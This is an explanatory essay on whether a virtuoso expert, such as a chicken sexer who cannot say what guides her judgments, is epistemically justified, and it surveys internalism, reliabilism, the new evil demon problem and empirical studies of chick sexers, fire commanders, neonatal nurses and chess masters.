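# Epistemic internalism and the virtuoso expert: can a belief be justified when the expert cannot say what supports it?

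## What do internalists and reliabilists disagree about?

Epistemic internalists hold that whatever justifies a belief is either in the believer's mind or accessible to her by reflection. Externalists hold that other facts can also count. Reliabilists, the best-known externalists, look mainly at whether the belief was formed in a way that usually leads to truth. In ordinary life the internalist and reliabilist standards usually give the same result, because most beliefs a careful person can defend were formed reliably. They diverge in the case of a virtuoso expert, someone whose judgments are highly reliable but who cannot say, even on reflection, what they rest on. If her beliefs are justified, then justification does not always require the believer to be able to find its source by reflecting.

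### Justification, truth and knowledge

A belief is epistemically justified when someone holds it properly with regard to truth. A patient may do better because she believes she will recover, but that benefit is not a sign that the belief is true, so it doesn't epistemically justify the belief.

Justification is different from truth. A lucky guess is true but not justified, and a traveller who trusts a timetable that the railway changed an hour ago has a justified but false belief. Justification is also different from knowledge. Many philosophers took knowledge to be justified true belief until Edmund Gettier showed in 1963 that a belief can be justified and true without being knowledge. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in Epistemology* gives a standard case. Smith sees a colleague, Jones, drive a Ford to work every day, hears him talk about the joys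 of owning one, and concludes that someone in the office owns a Ford. Jones is only pretending to own one. Another colleague, Brown, does own a Ford, but Smith doesn't know this. Smith's belief is justified and true, but most people would not call it knowledge.

Justification is still commonly thought necessary for knowledge, though some externalists deny this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalist vs. Externalist Conceptions of Epistemic Justification* therefore treats the dispute about knowledge separately from the dispute about justification. The separation is useful for discussing experts, because someone could grant that an expert knows something and still deny that she is justified in believing it.

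Another distinction that matters throughout the debate is between propositional justification, which is having good reasons to believe something, and doxastic justification, which requires believing it for those reasons. Suppose the Chicago Bears have a superior defence and a fine running back, which give Mike Ditka, their former coach, excellent reasons to believe they will win the Super Bowl. If he ignores those reasons and believes it because he badly wants it to be true, he has propositional justification but not doxastic justification. Most philosophers think that the link doxastic justification requires between reasons and belief is at least partly causal.

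Internalists usually confine their thesis to propositional justification because people generally cannot discover by reflection what caused their beliefs. An internalist who also required access to those causes would have to count very few beliefs as justified.

### Access and the mind

In *Internalism Defended* (2001), Feldman and Conee collected definitions of internalism from the literature and found two different ideas in them. The first is access internalism, which they call "accessibilism". It is the view that what justifies a belief must be available to the believer through introspection or reflection. Laurence BonJour, whom they quote, describes it as requiring that all the factors needed to justify a person's belief be "cognitively accessible to that person".

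Access internalists disagree about what a believer must have access to. On a modest version, she needs access to her grounds, such as the experience or the other belief that supports what she thinks. On a more demanding version, she must also be able to tell that those grounds are good enough. Access internalists also disagree about how long access may take. Suppose an expert cannot recall her grounds when asked, but could work them out in an hour. She has access to them if slow reflection counts, but not if only immediate recall does.

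The other idea concerns where the justifying facts are. Mentalism is the view that if two people are exactly alike mentally, the same beliefs are justified for both, and to the same degree, however different their surroundings are. This is so whether or not they can access the mental states concerned. Feldman and Conee, who defend mentalism, say that the justification of a person's beliefs supervenes on her mental states, events and conditions, meaning that the justification cannot differ unless those differ too. They include both what is passing through her mind now and what she has stored, such as a belief about the capital of France while she is thinking about dinner. The thesis covers possible people as well as actual ones.

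Feldman and Conee suspect that philosophers rarely distinguished access internalism from mentalism because they assumed that we can reach all and only the relevant mental states by reflection. If we can't reach some of the relevant states, the two views can differ on whether a belief is justified. Suppose two hikers, Ana and Ben, both believe that a certain berry is poisonous. They have the same conscious experiences and could bring the same things to mind by trying. But Ana also has a memory of a botany lesson about that berry, buried so deeply that she could never recall it. An access internalist must say that this memory makes no difference to what the two are justified in believing, while a mentalist can say that it does, because their minds differ.

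Mentalists still have to decide which mental states justify a belief, and Feldman has argued that only current ones do. The difference between mentalism and accessibilism still matters for the virtuoso expert. If she takes in a feature of the situation without noticing it, her mind may hold something that bears on her judgment but that she will never find by reflection.

Each version of internalism faces an objection. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many philosophers suspect that having access to a fact is simply knowing it. If so, explaining justification by access, and then knowledge by justification, is circular. Mentalists avoid the circle, but critics object that internalism without access is not really internalism, since it no longer ties justification to what the believer can make out for herself.

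### Externalism and reliable processes

Externalists deny internalism, holding that justification can depend on facts outside the believer's mind or beyond what the believer can know by reflection. Because externalism is defined by what it denies, it includes a wide range of theories. For example, a philosopher who requires both good reasons and a reliable method is an externalist, since two people with the same reasons could use methods that differ in reliability.

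Process reliabilism, the best-known form, is the view that a belief is justified if the process that produced it yields mostly true beliefs. Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, reached this view by comparing ways of forming beliefs. Beliefs formed by wishful thinking, guesswork, confused reasoning or hasty generalization seem unjustified, while those formed by ordinary perception, memory, sound reasoning or introspection seem justified. Goldman proposed that the processes in the first group share a tendency to produce false beliefs and those in the second a tendency to produce true ones. Degrees of justification fit the same pattern. Someone who has had a good look at a mountain goat from thirty yards is better justified in believing it is a mountain goat than someone who glimpsed it from far away, and close, unhurried looking is also more reliable.

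Goldman's basic principle is that a belief is justified if it results from a reliable cognitive process. He set no exact threshold for reliability. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008) adds that presumably well over half of the beliefs it produces must be true. Goldman also left open how broadly or narrowly to describe a process, which epistemologists call the generality problem. He adjusted the principle for reasoning, because even perfect logic can lead to false conclusions when the premises are false. Reasoning must be reliable when its premises are true, and the premises must themselves be justified.

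A further case led Goldman to add a condition. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia at the age of seven and that his apparent memories of that time are false. They made the story up, and Jones's memories are genuine and produced by a reliable process. Yet if he ignores his parents' testimony and keeps believing his memories, his beliefs no longer seem justified. Goldman therefore required that the believer have no other reliable process available which, if she had used it too, would have led her to give up the belief. Weighing his parents' testimony would have been such a process for Jones. Information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have, as this testimony does, is called a defeater. Under the amended theory, a believer's own information can count against her belief, but she does not need any information in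 its favour for it to be justified.

This last feature allows the theory to count a virtuoso expert's belief as justified. Goldman expressly declined to assume that a person with a justified belief can state a justification for it, or even that she has one. In his example, someone learned a fact long ago from a compelling source, has since forgotten the source, and cannot defend the belief when asked. Goldman counts the belief as justified because it has a good history. An internalist might reply that this person once had reasons she could have stated, which may not be true of every expert.

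Goldman and the internalists are partly answering different questions, since he was writing mainly about doxastic justification and they are mainly concerned with propositional justification. But Goldman also gave an account of propositional justification, on which a person is justified in believing something she does not yet believe if a reliable operation is available to her that would lead her from her present state of mind to a justified belief in it. Internalists disagree directly with this account because it does not require her to be able to discover by reflection whether the operation is reliable.

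### The believer's perspective and the link to truth

Much of the attraction of internalism comes from thinking about justification from the believer's side. An investor who is asked why she expects a company's shares to fall has to cite something she is aware of, so she can hardly cite the reliability of a mental process she knows nothing about. David Armstrong, an early externalist, replied that what people use to tell whether a condition holds may differ from what makes it hold. For example, a correct definition of albinism might be useless for recognizing people who have it. The investor example shows what she can appeal to in defending her belief, but internalists need a further argument to show that nothing else could justify it. Some look for that argument in ideas of duty and blame.

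Feldman and Conee argue instead from pairs of cases. Bob and Ray sit in an air-conditioned hotel lobby, and both believe that the day is very warm, based on yesterday's newspaper forecast. Bob then goes outside and feels the heat. His belief is now better justified than Ray's because of a change in his mind. Feldman and Conee conclude from this and four similar examples that differences in justification always have a mental origin, though they grant that they have not proved there are no exceptions. A reliabilist can accept the verdict on Bob and Ray, since feeling the heat is also a more reliable guide to the weather than a day-old forecast. A case that separates the theories would need two people whose minds are alike but whose reliability differs.

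Graham's *The New Evil Demon Problem at 40* presents the new evil demon problem with two characters. Norma is an ordinary woman who walks round a park and forms true beliefs about what she sees. Vicki is her psychological duplicate, and everything looks the same to her, but she is floating in a vat while a computer feeds her senses false experiences. She cannot detect the deception. Nearly all her beliefs about her surroundings are false, and perception in her world is thoroughly unreliable. Most epistemologists who have discussed the case feel that Vicki's beliefs are nonetheless as well justified as Norma's, since she responds to her experiences just as she should. If they are right, an unreliable process can produce a justified belief, so reliability is not necessary for justification.

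The demon in the name comes from Descartes, who used the possibility of a deceiver to ask whether anyone knows anything about the external world. The newer problem, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The New Evil Demon Problem* explains, sets that doubt aside. The question is how Vicki's beliefs compare with Norma's, assuming that nothing is wrong with Norma's. The objection first appeared in print in Lehrer and Cohen's *Justification, truth, and coherence* (1983), where a note credits Cohen with the criticisms of reliabilism.

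Reliabilists have responded in two main ways. Some deny that Vicki's beliefs are justified and say that internalists have mistaken her rationality for justification. Others agree that she is justified but look for the reliability outside her own surroundings. For a related puzzle, Goldman suggested in 1979 that we judge a process by how well it does in the actual world, where perception works. Graham finds this unsatisfactory because creatures in another possible world might have a faculty that works perfectly there, and it would be odd to deny that their beliefs are justified just because the faculty does not exist here. *The New Evil Demon Problem and the Nature of Evidence* (2025) offers a view on which radically different things can serve as evidence. Norma and Vicki could then both be justified without having the same evidence, and the feeling that they are on a par would give less support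 to internalism.

Reliabilists are motivated by the link between justification and truth. Someone who wants a justified belief about whether a bridge will hold wants one that is likely to be true. Reliabilists can readily say that justification is worth having because it is a good way to reach the truth. Internalists who take the demon case to show that reliability "has nothing to do with epistemic justification", as John Pollock and Joseph Cruz concluded, need another explanation of why justification is worth having. Lehrer and Cohen accepted that they needed one. They called the connection between truth and justification a central issue in epistemology, argued that reliabilists make it too strong, and tried to account for it through the believer's own higher-level convictions about what is probable.

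Even if the internalist reading of the demon case is correct, it shows only that a believer can be justified without being reliable. The other half of the dispute is whether reliability alone can justify her belief when she reflects and finds nothing she can point to in its support. The virtuoso expert is a better test of that question.

### How philosophers divide

Neither side has persuaded most philosophers. In a survey that David Bourget and David Chalmers conducted in 2009 and published in 2014, 42.7% of the philosophers favoured externalism about justification, 26.4% favoured internalism, and 30.8% gave some other answer (cited in Ahlstrom-Vij 2019, *Esoteric Reliabilism*).

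The current figures come from the 2020 survey by PhilPapers, an online index of philosophical research. Of 1,621 respondents, 50.5% accept or lean towards externalism and 35.7% internalism (PhilPapers, *Epistemic justification*). These totals include people who endorsed more than one view. Without them, the shares are 45.3% and 30.4%.

The rise since 2009 mostly reflects changes in who was surveyed and how answers were counted. The 2020 survey covered a wider group of philosophers, and its headline percentages exclude anyone who skipped the question or did not know the issue well enough. When PhilPapers compares similar departments and counts answers the same way, externalism stands at 42.9% and internalism at 27.9%, so opinion barely changed in eleven years.

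Not all externalists are reliabilists either. PhilPapers' *Justification* reports responses to a separate question about theories of justification. Reliabilism was the most popular theory, with 33.6% of 950 respondents. Another 25.2% chose non-reliabilist foundationalism, on which some beliefs are justified without support from others, and 23.7% chose coherentism, on which beliefs are justified by how well they fit together.

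## What exactly is the objection from the virtuoso expert?

The usual example of a virtuoso expert is a chicken sexer, someone who sorts newly hatched chicks into males and females. In the story philosophers tell, an experienced sexer judges a chick's sex almost without error but can't say how she does it. She may even give the wrong explanation. Star (2008), in *Moral Knowledge, Epistemic Externalism, and Intuitionism*, retells a version in which sexers think they go by sight when they actually go by smell. Star finds it tempting to say that such a sexer still knows the chick is male, because she isn't right by luck. The example doesn't depend on whether real sexers work this way.

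### The argument

The objection to access internalism has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The expert's belief that the chick is male is justified.
2. Nothing the expert can find by reflection justifies that belief.
3. So a belief can be justified even though nothing the believer can find by reflection justifies it.

The conclusion contradicts access internalism and follows from the premises, so an access internalist has to reject one of them.

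Many philosophers support the first premise by saying that the expert knows the chick's sex. Star puts the argument in terms of knowledge because ordinary people talk far more about knowing things than about being justified. But the step from knowledge to justification is open to dispute. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Foley thinks that chicken sexers may have knowledge without justification.

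How natural the step from knowledge to justification seems depends partly on what "justification" means. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers use the word for whatever knowledge requires besides true belief. For them, granting that the expert knows something means granting that she is justified in believing it. Others tie the word to logical notions such as consistency and implication. On that usage, it is much less obvious that her belief is justified if she can't connect it to anything else she thinks.

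The second premise is stronger than the claim that the expert can't say how she does it. That inability shows that she doesn't know what causes her belief, and most access internalists don't require people to know that. A sexer who unwittingly goes by smell might still have a good reason of another kind, such as the knowledge that she is nearly always right. To establish the second premise, an externalist has to rule out every accessible source of support, not just the cue. An internalist who points to such a source must also say whether the expert's belief rests on it. If it doesn't, the expert, like Ditka, has propositional but not doxastic justification.

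Reliabilists accept both premises. Internalists who reject the first say that the expert is reliable but not justified, and some add that she has knowledge anyway. An internalist who separates subjective from objective blame can also reject the first premise, replying that we admire a judgment that meets an objective standard, but that justification depends on how well the expert handled the matter from her own perspective.

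Internalists who reject the second premise seek accessible support in how the chick looks to the expert, in her past success or in her training. Mentalists can accept the whole argument because its conclusion is only about access.

### Three different experts

Douglas Gasking gave an early version of the example in 1962. His trainee looks at photographs of chicks, judges the sex of each one and then hears whether he was right. He eventually becomes completely reliable but still can't explain his judgments. Foley in 1987 and Linda Zagzebski in 1996 discussed a different trainee, who has become good at the task but has no reason yet to think so because nobody has tested him. In 1998 Robert Brandom added the mistake about sight and smell. In 2005 Duncan Pritchard called the case "notorious" for dividing internalists and externalists.

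According to Horsey (2002), in *The art of chicken sexing*, the case interests psychologists because it involves a learned ability that introspection can't reach, and philosophers because it seems to be an example of knowledge without rational justification.

The changes to the story affect what evidence the expert has. An informed expert knows that her past judgments have been mostly right. Star points out that working sexers know this, since their employers tell them how they are doing and keep paying them. An informed expert can reason that the chick strikes her as male, that she is rarely wrong when this happens, and that the chick is therefore probably male. She doesn't need to know which cue she is using. Gasking's trainee can reason in the same way once he has heard enough of his results.

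A naive expert has no record of how often she has been right. Star imagines people who spend their lives judging the sex of chicks on a factory line and never hear from outside whether they are right. They could compare their judgments with one another, but agreement wouldn't show an internalist that they know anything, because they might all be making the same mistake. It is hard to see how ordinary training could produce a naive expert, since the feedback that improves her judgment also tells her how often she is right. Anyone who uses the example has to suppose that she has forgotten her results or picked up the skill in some other way.

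A chick may look male to a naive expert even if she can't say why. Bird-watchers use the word "jizz" for the overall look that lets them identify a bird seen too briefly or from too far away to make out its separate features. Horsey compares this with chicken sexing because the bird-watcher recognizes the overall look but can't say which features make it up. That look is still part of her conscious experience, and some internalists think such an experience can justify a belief.

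A blank expert lacks even that, because male and female chicks look, smell and feel exactly the same to her. When she examines one, she simply finds herself believing that it is male, and she is nearly always right. Some cue must be guiding her, but it doesn't affect anything she experiences, and she has never learned how accurate she is.

| | Can she identify her cues? | Do the chicks appear different to her? | Does she know her track record? | Threat to access internalism | Threat to mentalism |
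|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed expert | No | Yes | Yes | Weak, since her record can support her belief | Weak, for the same reason |
| Naive expert | No | Yes | No | Serious if the appearance doesn't justify her belief | Only if neither the appearance nor anything else in her mind justifies it |
| Blank expert | No | No | No | Serious | Only if nothing in her mind, conscious or not, justifies her belief |

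The threat to mentalism is smaller because mentalism is a claim about people with the same mental states. Suppose a guesser examines the same chick as the blank expert, has the same conscious experiences, and also comes to believe that it is male. If only the expert is justified, then mentalists who think justification depends only on conscious experience are wrong. But mentalists who think it also depends on unconscious perception can say that only the expert's mind has registered the cue.

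To refute this broader mentalism, an externalist would need two people whose unconscious states are alike too. Suppose the expert has an exact mental duplicate who works with a breed in which the cue appears equally often in both sexes, so that only the expert is reliable. If only the expert is justified, mentalism is false. But anyone who thinks Vicki in her vat is as justified as Norma in the park will probably say the same of the duplicate and the expert. The expert is therefore mainly a problem for access internalists.

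### Why the blank expert is both the strongest case and the strangest

In theory, the blank expert gives externalists their best argument, because an internalist can't appeal to her record or to how the chick looks. If she is justified, it is hard to deny that justification can come from something she can't find by reflection.

She is also the least like real chick sexers. Expert sexers told Horsey's sources that they look at a chick and just "see" that it is male or female, which suggests that the chick does look some way to them. The closest report to a blank expert in Horsey's paper comes from R. D. Martin, who quotes a former colleague as saying, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel." This could mean that the chick looked no different from a female, or only that the sexer couldn't see the anatomical sign that usually marks a male. Either way, the sexer was a working professional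 and so presumably had a long record of success to rely on.

A blank expert also might not believe what she is supposed to believe. If the thought "male" came into her head for no apparent reason, and she had never learned that such thoughts were accurate, she would probably treat it as a guess. For the example to work, she has to be confident anyway, and that confidence makes her look less reasonable. In this respect she resembles Norman, a clairvoyant BonJour invented as a counterexample to externalism.

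The two premises are therefore hard to establish with the same expert. Almost everyone will agree that an informed expert is justified, but she has accessible evidence. A blank expert has none, but it is much less obvious that she is justified. The objection looks stronger than it is when someone combines the judgement that the informed expert is justified with the blank expert's lack of accessible evidence. The naive expert is the most useful test, because she is recognizable as a person and has no record to rely on. Whether she refutes access internalism depends on whether the way a chick looks to her can justify her belief.

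### Does everyday morality provide a better example?

Star thinks externalists should use ordinary moral knowledge as their example instead of chicken sexing. Most people are sure that it is wrong to torture someone just for fun, and that killing a person intentionally is normally wrong. Many have no good answer when asked what these beliefs rest on. After years of studying moral philosophy, Star admits to finding it hard to identify a basis for the belief about killing.

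Other people can offer an explanation of what supports their belief, but a bad one. Star imagines two religious believers, Jack and Jill, who each say that their moral knowledge comes from their own scripture. The scriptures contradict each other, so at least one of them is wrong about where the knowledge comes from. Yet it would be strange to conclude that this person doesn't know that killing is normally wrong. Star compares such believers to chicken sexers who think they are relying on sight when they are actually relying on smell.

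Star gives three reasons for preferring the moral examples. Moral knowledge is very common, while chicken sexers are rare. People disagree passionately about the basis of morality, but we don't want to say that they therefore lack basic moral knowledge. The third and main reason is that moral judgments get no equivalent of an employer's feedback. Nobody loses a job for holding a false moral belief, and general agreement is a poor substitute, since in the past almost everyone may have agreed that women were morally inferior to men. So ordinary moral believers are in much the same position as the workers on the factory line.

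An internalist could reply that some moral truths are self-evident, so that understanding them is enough to justify believing them. The same reply doesn't work for chick sexing, because nobody can tell a chick's sex just by understanding the sentence "This chick is male." Star answers that Jack and Jill believe killing is wrong, as far as they can tell, because of their scriptures, not because they understand the claim. The internalist might say that they *could* believe it on the basis of understanding alone. Star regards this as the most promising version of the reply but doubts that many people could sincerely appeal to their own understanding. Whether they could depends partly on what they would say after patient questioning, and Star's only evidence about that is familiar examples.

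The moral examples avoid the problem of feedback, but they make reliability harder to establish. Anyone who doubts a chicken sexer can wait five or six weeks until the chick's adult feathers show its sex, but there is no similar way to check moral judgments. A philosopher who calls ordinary people morally reliable has to assume that many of their moral beliefs are true, and the history of beliefs about women shows how badly a whole society can go wrong. Star replies to moral sceptics that the examples are meant to test our intuitions before we theorize, and that people feel surer of basic moral knowledge than of a sexer's knowledge of chicks. People may well feel surer, but this may be partly because torture for fun strikes us so vividly as wrong. An internalist can say that this vivid impression justifies the belief, just as she might say that the look of a chick justifies the naive expert's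 belief.

### "Virtuoso epistemology" and the virtuoso performer

Some philosophers use experts as more than a counterexample. Lynn Holt introduced the phrase "virtuoso epistemology" in a 2002 book, *Apprehension*. According to Holt's *Curriculum Vitae* (2022), Holt and Bryan Norwood then published a paper called "Virtuoso Epistemology" in *The Philosophical Forum* in 2013. Their abstract on PhilPeople describes a theory that emphasizes "persons over principles, expertise over method, and extraordinary achievement over routine performance". They present it as a more radical alternative to existing virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge or justification through the believer's intellectual abilities or character.

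The central idea in Holt's book is apprehension, a trained ability to see things correctly. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Apprehension*, a review of the book, explains that for Holt the expert's understanding comes before any rules. People write the rules down afterwards to summarize what experts did or to teach beginners, and the rules don't predict how experts will handle a new case. Holt also holds that someone who makes a discovery by exercising intellectual virtue is thereby justified, and needs no separate method to confirm it.

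Holt's virtuoso is quite unlike a chicken sexer, so this supports the objection's first premise less than it seems to. Holt's example is Copernicus, whose astronomical system had technical failings but who understood the principles of his field well enough to see how to reform it. Holt distinguishes apprehension from technical skill and denies that a virtue is just a reliable mechanism that anyone could have. A sexer might have such a mechanism without understanding anything about chicks. Copernicus could have said a good deal in support of his views, so he is a poor example of someone who lacks access to what justifies his beliefs.

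The reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that Holt's theory is elitist. If experts set the standard for good judgment, the rest of us need a way to tell who the experts are. People recognized the merit of figures like Copernicus only in retrospect, and at the time authority would have gone to whoever the established institutions favoured. The chicken sexer doesn't raise this difficulty, because anyone can count her mistakes once the chicks have grown.

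In everyday English a virtuoso is usually a musician, but skill in playing music doesn't support the same conclusion. A violinist may play a difficult passage perfectly without being able to explain how she moves her bow. Her playing is neither true nor false, so the question of whether it is epistemically justified doesn't arise. That question does arise when she listens to a pupil and judges that one of the strings is flat, because she then has a belief that could be mistaken. The same distinction between skill and belief applies to the chick sexer. A worker could learn to drop chicks into the right boxes without forming any belief about their sex, so her accuracy alone would not show that she had a justified belief.

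Skilled action could still matter indirectly. *Knowing How* (Bengson and Moffett 2012) collects essays on whether knowing how to do something is simply an ability or is connected with knowing that something is the case. If the violinist's skill consists partly in knowing that a certain way of bowing works, we can ask what justifies her in believing it. But a philosopher would first have to show that her skill involves such a belief. This step isn't needed for the chick sexer, whose judgment that a chick is male is already a belief.

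## Are real experts reliable, and do they lack access to what guides them?

Professional chick sexers are about as accurate as philosophers suppose, but they know more about what guides them than philosophers think. The same is true of many nurses and fire commanders who attribute their judgments to intuition.

"She can't say how she does it" might mean several things. An expert may notice a cue but have no words for it, just as most people can recognize a friend's voice but couldn't describe it. She may not notice the cue, or she may name the wrong one. Or she may be unable to say how she does it in general, but mention the cue when someone takes her back through a particular case.

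Some of these cases are much less of a problem for access internalism than others. If she notices the cue, it is part of her experience, and she can reach it by reflection even if she can't describe it. If she remembers it only with help, whether she has access to it depends on how much time and prompting we allow for reflection. If she names the wrong cue, she is mistaken about what causes her belief, but she may still be conscious of the right one. Only a cue that never enters her experience is clearly beyond her reflection.

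### What chick sexers know

Irving Biederman, a psychologist who studies perception, tried on and off for almost twenty years to work out from published pictures how anyone could tell male chicks from female ones. In *Sexing Day-Old Chicks*, Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) report putting the question to Heimer Carlson, who had sexed 55 million chicks over 50 years. A sexer turns out the chick's vent and looks for about half a second at the "bead", a bump the size of a pinhead. Carlson circled this area on copies of the pictures. Biederman and Shiffrar compared the circled areas and saw that the male bead was convex, while the female one was flat or concave. They sketched the difference, and Carlson agreed that it told the sexes apart.

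They then tested whether novices could use this difference. Thirty-six students and academics with no experience of chick sexing guessed the sex of the chicks in 18 pictures, half of which showed males. They averaged 60.5% correct. Half of the participants then spent about a minute reading a sheet that explained where to find the bead and what shape to look for. When they judged the pictures again, they got 84% right. Those who took the test twice without reading the sheet did slightly worse the second time, so practice doesn't explain the improvement.

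Five professional sexers with an average of 24 years' experience got only 72% of the same pictures right. The pictures came from a poultry researcher who wanted to illustrate rare and difficult types, and all five professionals got one wrong because the camera angle made a concave bead look convex. They were also used to live chicks, where a sexer can press on the bead and watch its shape change. The result therefore doesn't mean that a minute's reading had made the novices better at the job. When Biederman and Shiffrar adjusted the scores for how often each type occurs, the professionals' average rose to 84% and the instructed novices' to 90%.

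The mistakes people made are better evidence that professionals use the shape of the bead. The pictures novices found hard correlated only weakly with the ones professionals found hard before the novices read the sheet (0.21), but strongly afterwards (0.82). If the professionals relied on something quite different, learning about the bead shouldn't have led novices to make similar mistakes. The professionals may also use other cues, as Biederman and Shiffrar think they do for rare types, in which the shape of the bead is hard to make out.

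So the main cue can be stated in a sentence, and some sexers had come close to stating it. They said they looked for the bead, and they described males as "round" and females as "pointy". But none of them remembered seeing a simple diagram during training. They had learned by sexing live birds while an expert checked the results, and they thought of the job largely as learning many "types". One sexer put the number at 45 for each sex, and another had heard there were over a thousand.

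Horsey, by contrast, describes sexers who often have no idea how they decide. Both accounts could be right, since a sexer might know that she looks for a round bead in ordinary cases but recognize a rare kind of male by a feature she has never singled out. Horsey's evidence is thinner, though, because it comes mainly from what one professional, R. D. Martin, wrote about the work. Neither paper supports the version of the story in which sexers rely on smell but think they rely on sight. The novices did well with pictures alone, so sight is enough for much of the task.

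Horsey also argues that when a sexer "just sees" that a chick is male, she is responding to separate features. The argument relies partly on research into reading. Fluent readers feel that they take in a word as a whole. But when psychologists showed people the word "rows" and asked whether it was a flower, they often said yes, because it sounds like "rose". They saw the letters but didn't realize they were turning them into sounds. A sexer might likewise see the shape of a bead without knowing that its shape makes the chick look male to her.

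The sexers whom Biederman and Shiffrar interviewed also knew how accurate they were. They said they took about two and a half months to reach 95% accuracy, and that at their best they got 99.4% right while sexing 960 birds an hour. These are their own figures, but hatcheries kept careful records because they paid sexers by results. In the 1960s one hatchery paid a cent for each correct bird and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer who was right 97% of the time would have owed the hatchery money.

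### Fire commanders and neonatal nurses

*Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) describes a firefighter who led his crew into a burning house and turned a hose on what seemed to be the source of the fire. The water had less effect than he expected, so he tried again, and noticed that the house was getting very hot and very quiet. He did not know what was happening, but he ordered everyone out, and within a minute the floor collapsed. The real fire was in the basement. He attributed his decision to a "sixth sense".

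Klein and colleagues think he reacted because the heat, the noise and the effect of the water didn't fit together the way he was used to. If so, he explained his decision wrongly, but he still knew that the house was hot and quiet and that the water wasn't working on the fire. He could have given those facts as reasons to leave, and they would have been good reasons even though he didn't know where the fire was.

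The story comes from interviews with 26 officers with an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a challenging incident. The interviewers then drew up a timeline and asked what the officer had noticed and considered at each stage. They found 156 points at which an officer could have chosen differently. In 127 of these, the officer had recognized a familiar kind of situation and done what usually works, without weighing one option against another. Many didn't feel they had made a decision.

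Yet officers who acted quickly could often name their cues. One watched for the white smoke that shows a fire is going out, and started to worry when he saw none after about 30 seconds. Another used the heat waves and steam coming off chemical tanks to judge when they were cool enough for the crew to switch from water to foam.

The interviews are better evidence about how officers think than about how often they are right. Klein and colleagues weren't studying whether the decisions were correct, and they came across some errors of judgment. The officers were also describing unusual incidents from memory, in some cases more than five years later. An officer may be more likely to remember a hunch that saved a crew from a collapsing floor than an evacuation that turned out to be unnecessary.

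Some nurses in neonatal intensive care could detect life-threatening infections in infants before blood tests came back positive, but at first they couldn't say how. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* reports this example. It is a 2009 paper by two psychologists, Daniel Kahneman, known for studying errors in intuitive judgment, and Gary Klein, known for studying its successes. When researchers asked the nurses about specific incidents, a range of cues emerged, including some that hadn't yet appeared in the medical or nursing literature and a few that were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. The researchers confirmed the findings with nurses at another hospital and used them to train new staff.

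Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used similar interviews to study how nurses recognize necrotizing enterocolitis, a dangerous bowel disease in newborns. Its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Fourteen of the nurses had at least five years' experience in neonatal intensive care, and their managers had nominated them as experts. Another five had one to three years' experience. The interviewers asked each nurse to describe a case in which she had correctly suspected the disease, a false alarm, and a case she had missed or mistaken for something else.

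Many of the signs the nurses mentioned, such as a swelling abdomen, were already in textbooks. But textbooks often just listed the signs, without separating early ones from late ones or explaining how to combine them. The experienced nurses had worked out how to do this. One or two early bowel signs would make a nurse suspicious. If she saw at least two of them together with signs of infection, she would usually alert a doctor or the nurse in charge.

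So the nurses knew things that weren't in the textbooks, but they could still bring them to mind. One sign on Militello's final list, the "look of the baby", is harder to pin down. It is an overall impression, like a bird-watcher's "jizz".

Militello was surprised to find few differences between the experts and the less experienced nurses. This may be because even the less experienced nurses had worked in nursing for at least two years. By contrast, *From beginner to expert*, a study of critical care nurses that used interviews and close observation, found that nurses at different levels of skill notice and respond to different things. If that is right, part of an expert nurse's skill lies in what she consciously perceives, so she can reflect on it.

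The interviews have an important weakness, because a nurse who names a cue after two hours of questions may be working out what would have made sense rather than remembering what guided her. Kahneman and Klein accept that people can't reliably explain their own decisions, and they treat the interviews as a basis for inference. Researchers still use the interviews to design courses. Militello (2026), for example, describes how they helped develop training in recognizing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. If new nurses improve after such a course, the cues must be useful, but the experts who named them might still have been using others. The chick-sexing study provides stronger evidence because it compared experts' mistakes with those of newly taught novices.

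### Chess masters

Chess researchers can study recognition without asking players to explain it. Adriaan de Groot had players look at a position for five seconds and then try to rebuild it from memory. Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, gave this test to three players, ranging from a novice to a master, and also asked them to copy a position that stayed in view. They inferred which pieces a player had taken in as a group from the player's glances while copying and pauses while rebuilding from memory.

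Strong chess players remember positions from real games much better than weak players do, but they lose most of this advantage when the pieces are placed randomly. This suggests that they recognize familiar arrangements and don't just have better general memories. Chase and Simon's study was very small, but later researchers found the same pattern in many other fields. Experts usually keep a small advantage even with random material.

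According to Kahneman and Klein, Chase and Simon estimated that a chess master can recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns. A master couldn't list them all, but she can see the whole board and can usually say something in favour of her move. Kahneman and Klein add that even grandmasters couldn't find some of the ideas that occurred to Bobby Fischer or Garry Kasparov, but could see that these ideas were good when someone led them through the moves.

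The reasons a master gives for a move may not be what brought it to mind. An internalist needn't worry about this if the master bases her belief that the move is good on those reasons, since they can then justify the belief wherever the idea came from. If the master was already certain and found the reasons afterwards, she may have only propositional justification.

### When are intuitions reliable?

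Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. First, the environment must be regular enough to provide valid cues, even if the expert doesn't know what they are. Second, the expert must have had a good opportunity to learn those cues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. A regular environment can still involve chance. A good poker player loses many hands but can learn which bets are favourable. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise exists but develops only under particular conditions.

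In a 1992 review that Kahneman and Klein discuss, James Shanteau found real expertise among livestock judges, test pilots, grain inspectors and chess masters, but poor performance among experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, court judges and intelligence analysts. Nurses and physicians were on both lists because they did some of their tasks well and others badly. Philip Tetlock later found that highly educated experts made long-term political forecasts no better than ordinary newspaper readers did. Kahneman and Klein think no amount of practice would have helped these experts, because history is too complicated to predict that far ahead.

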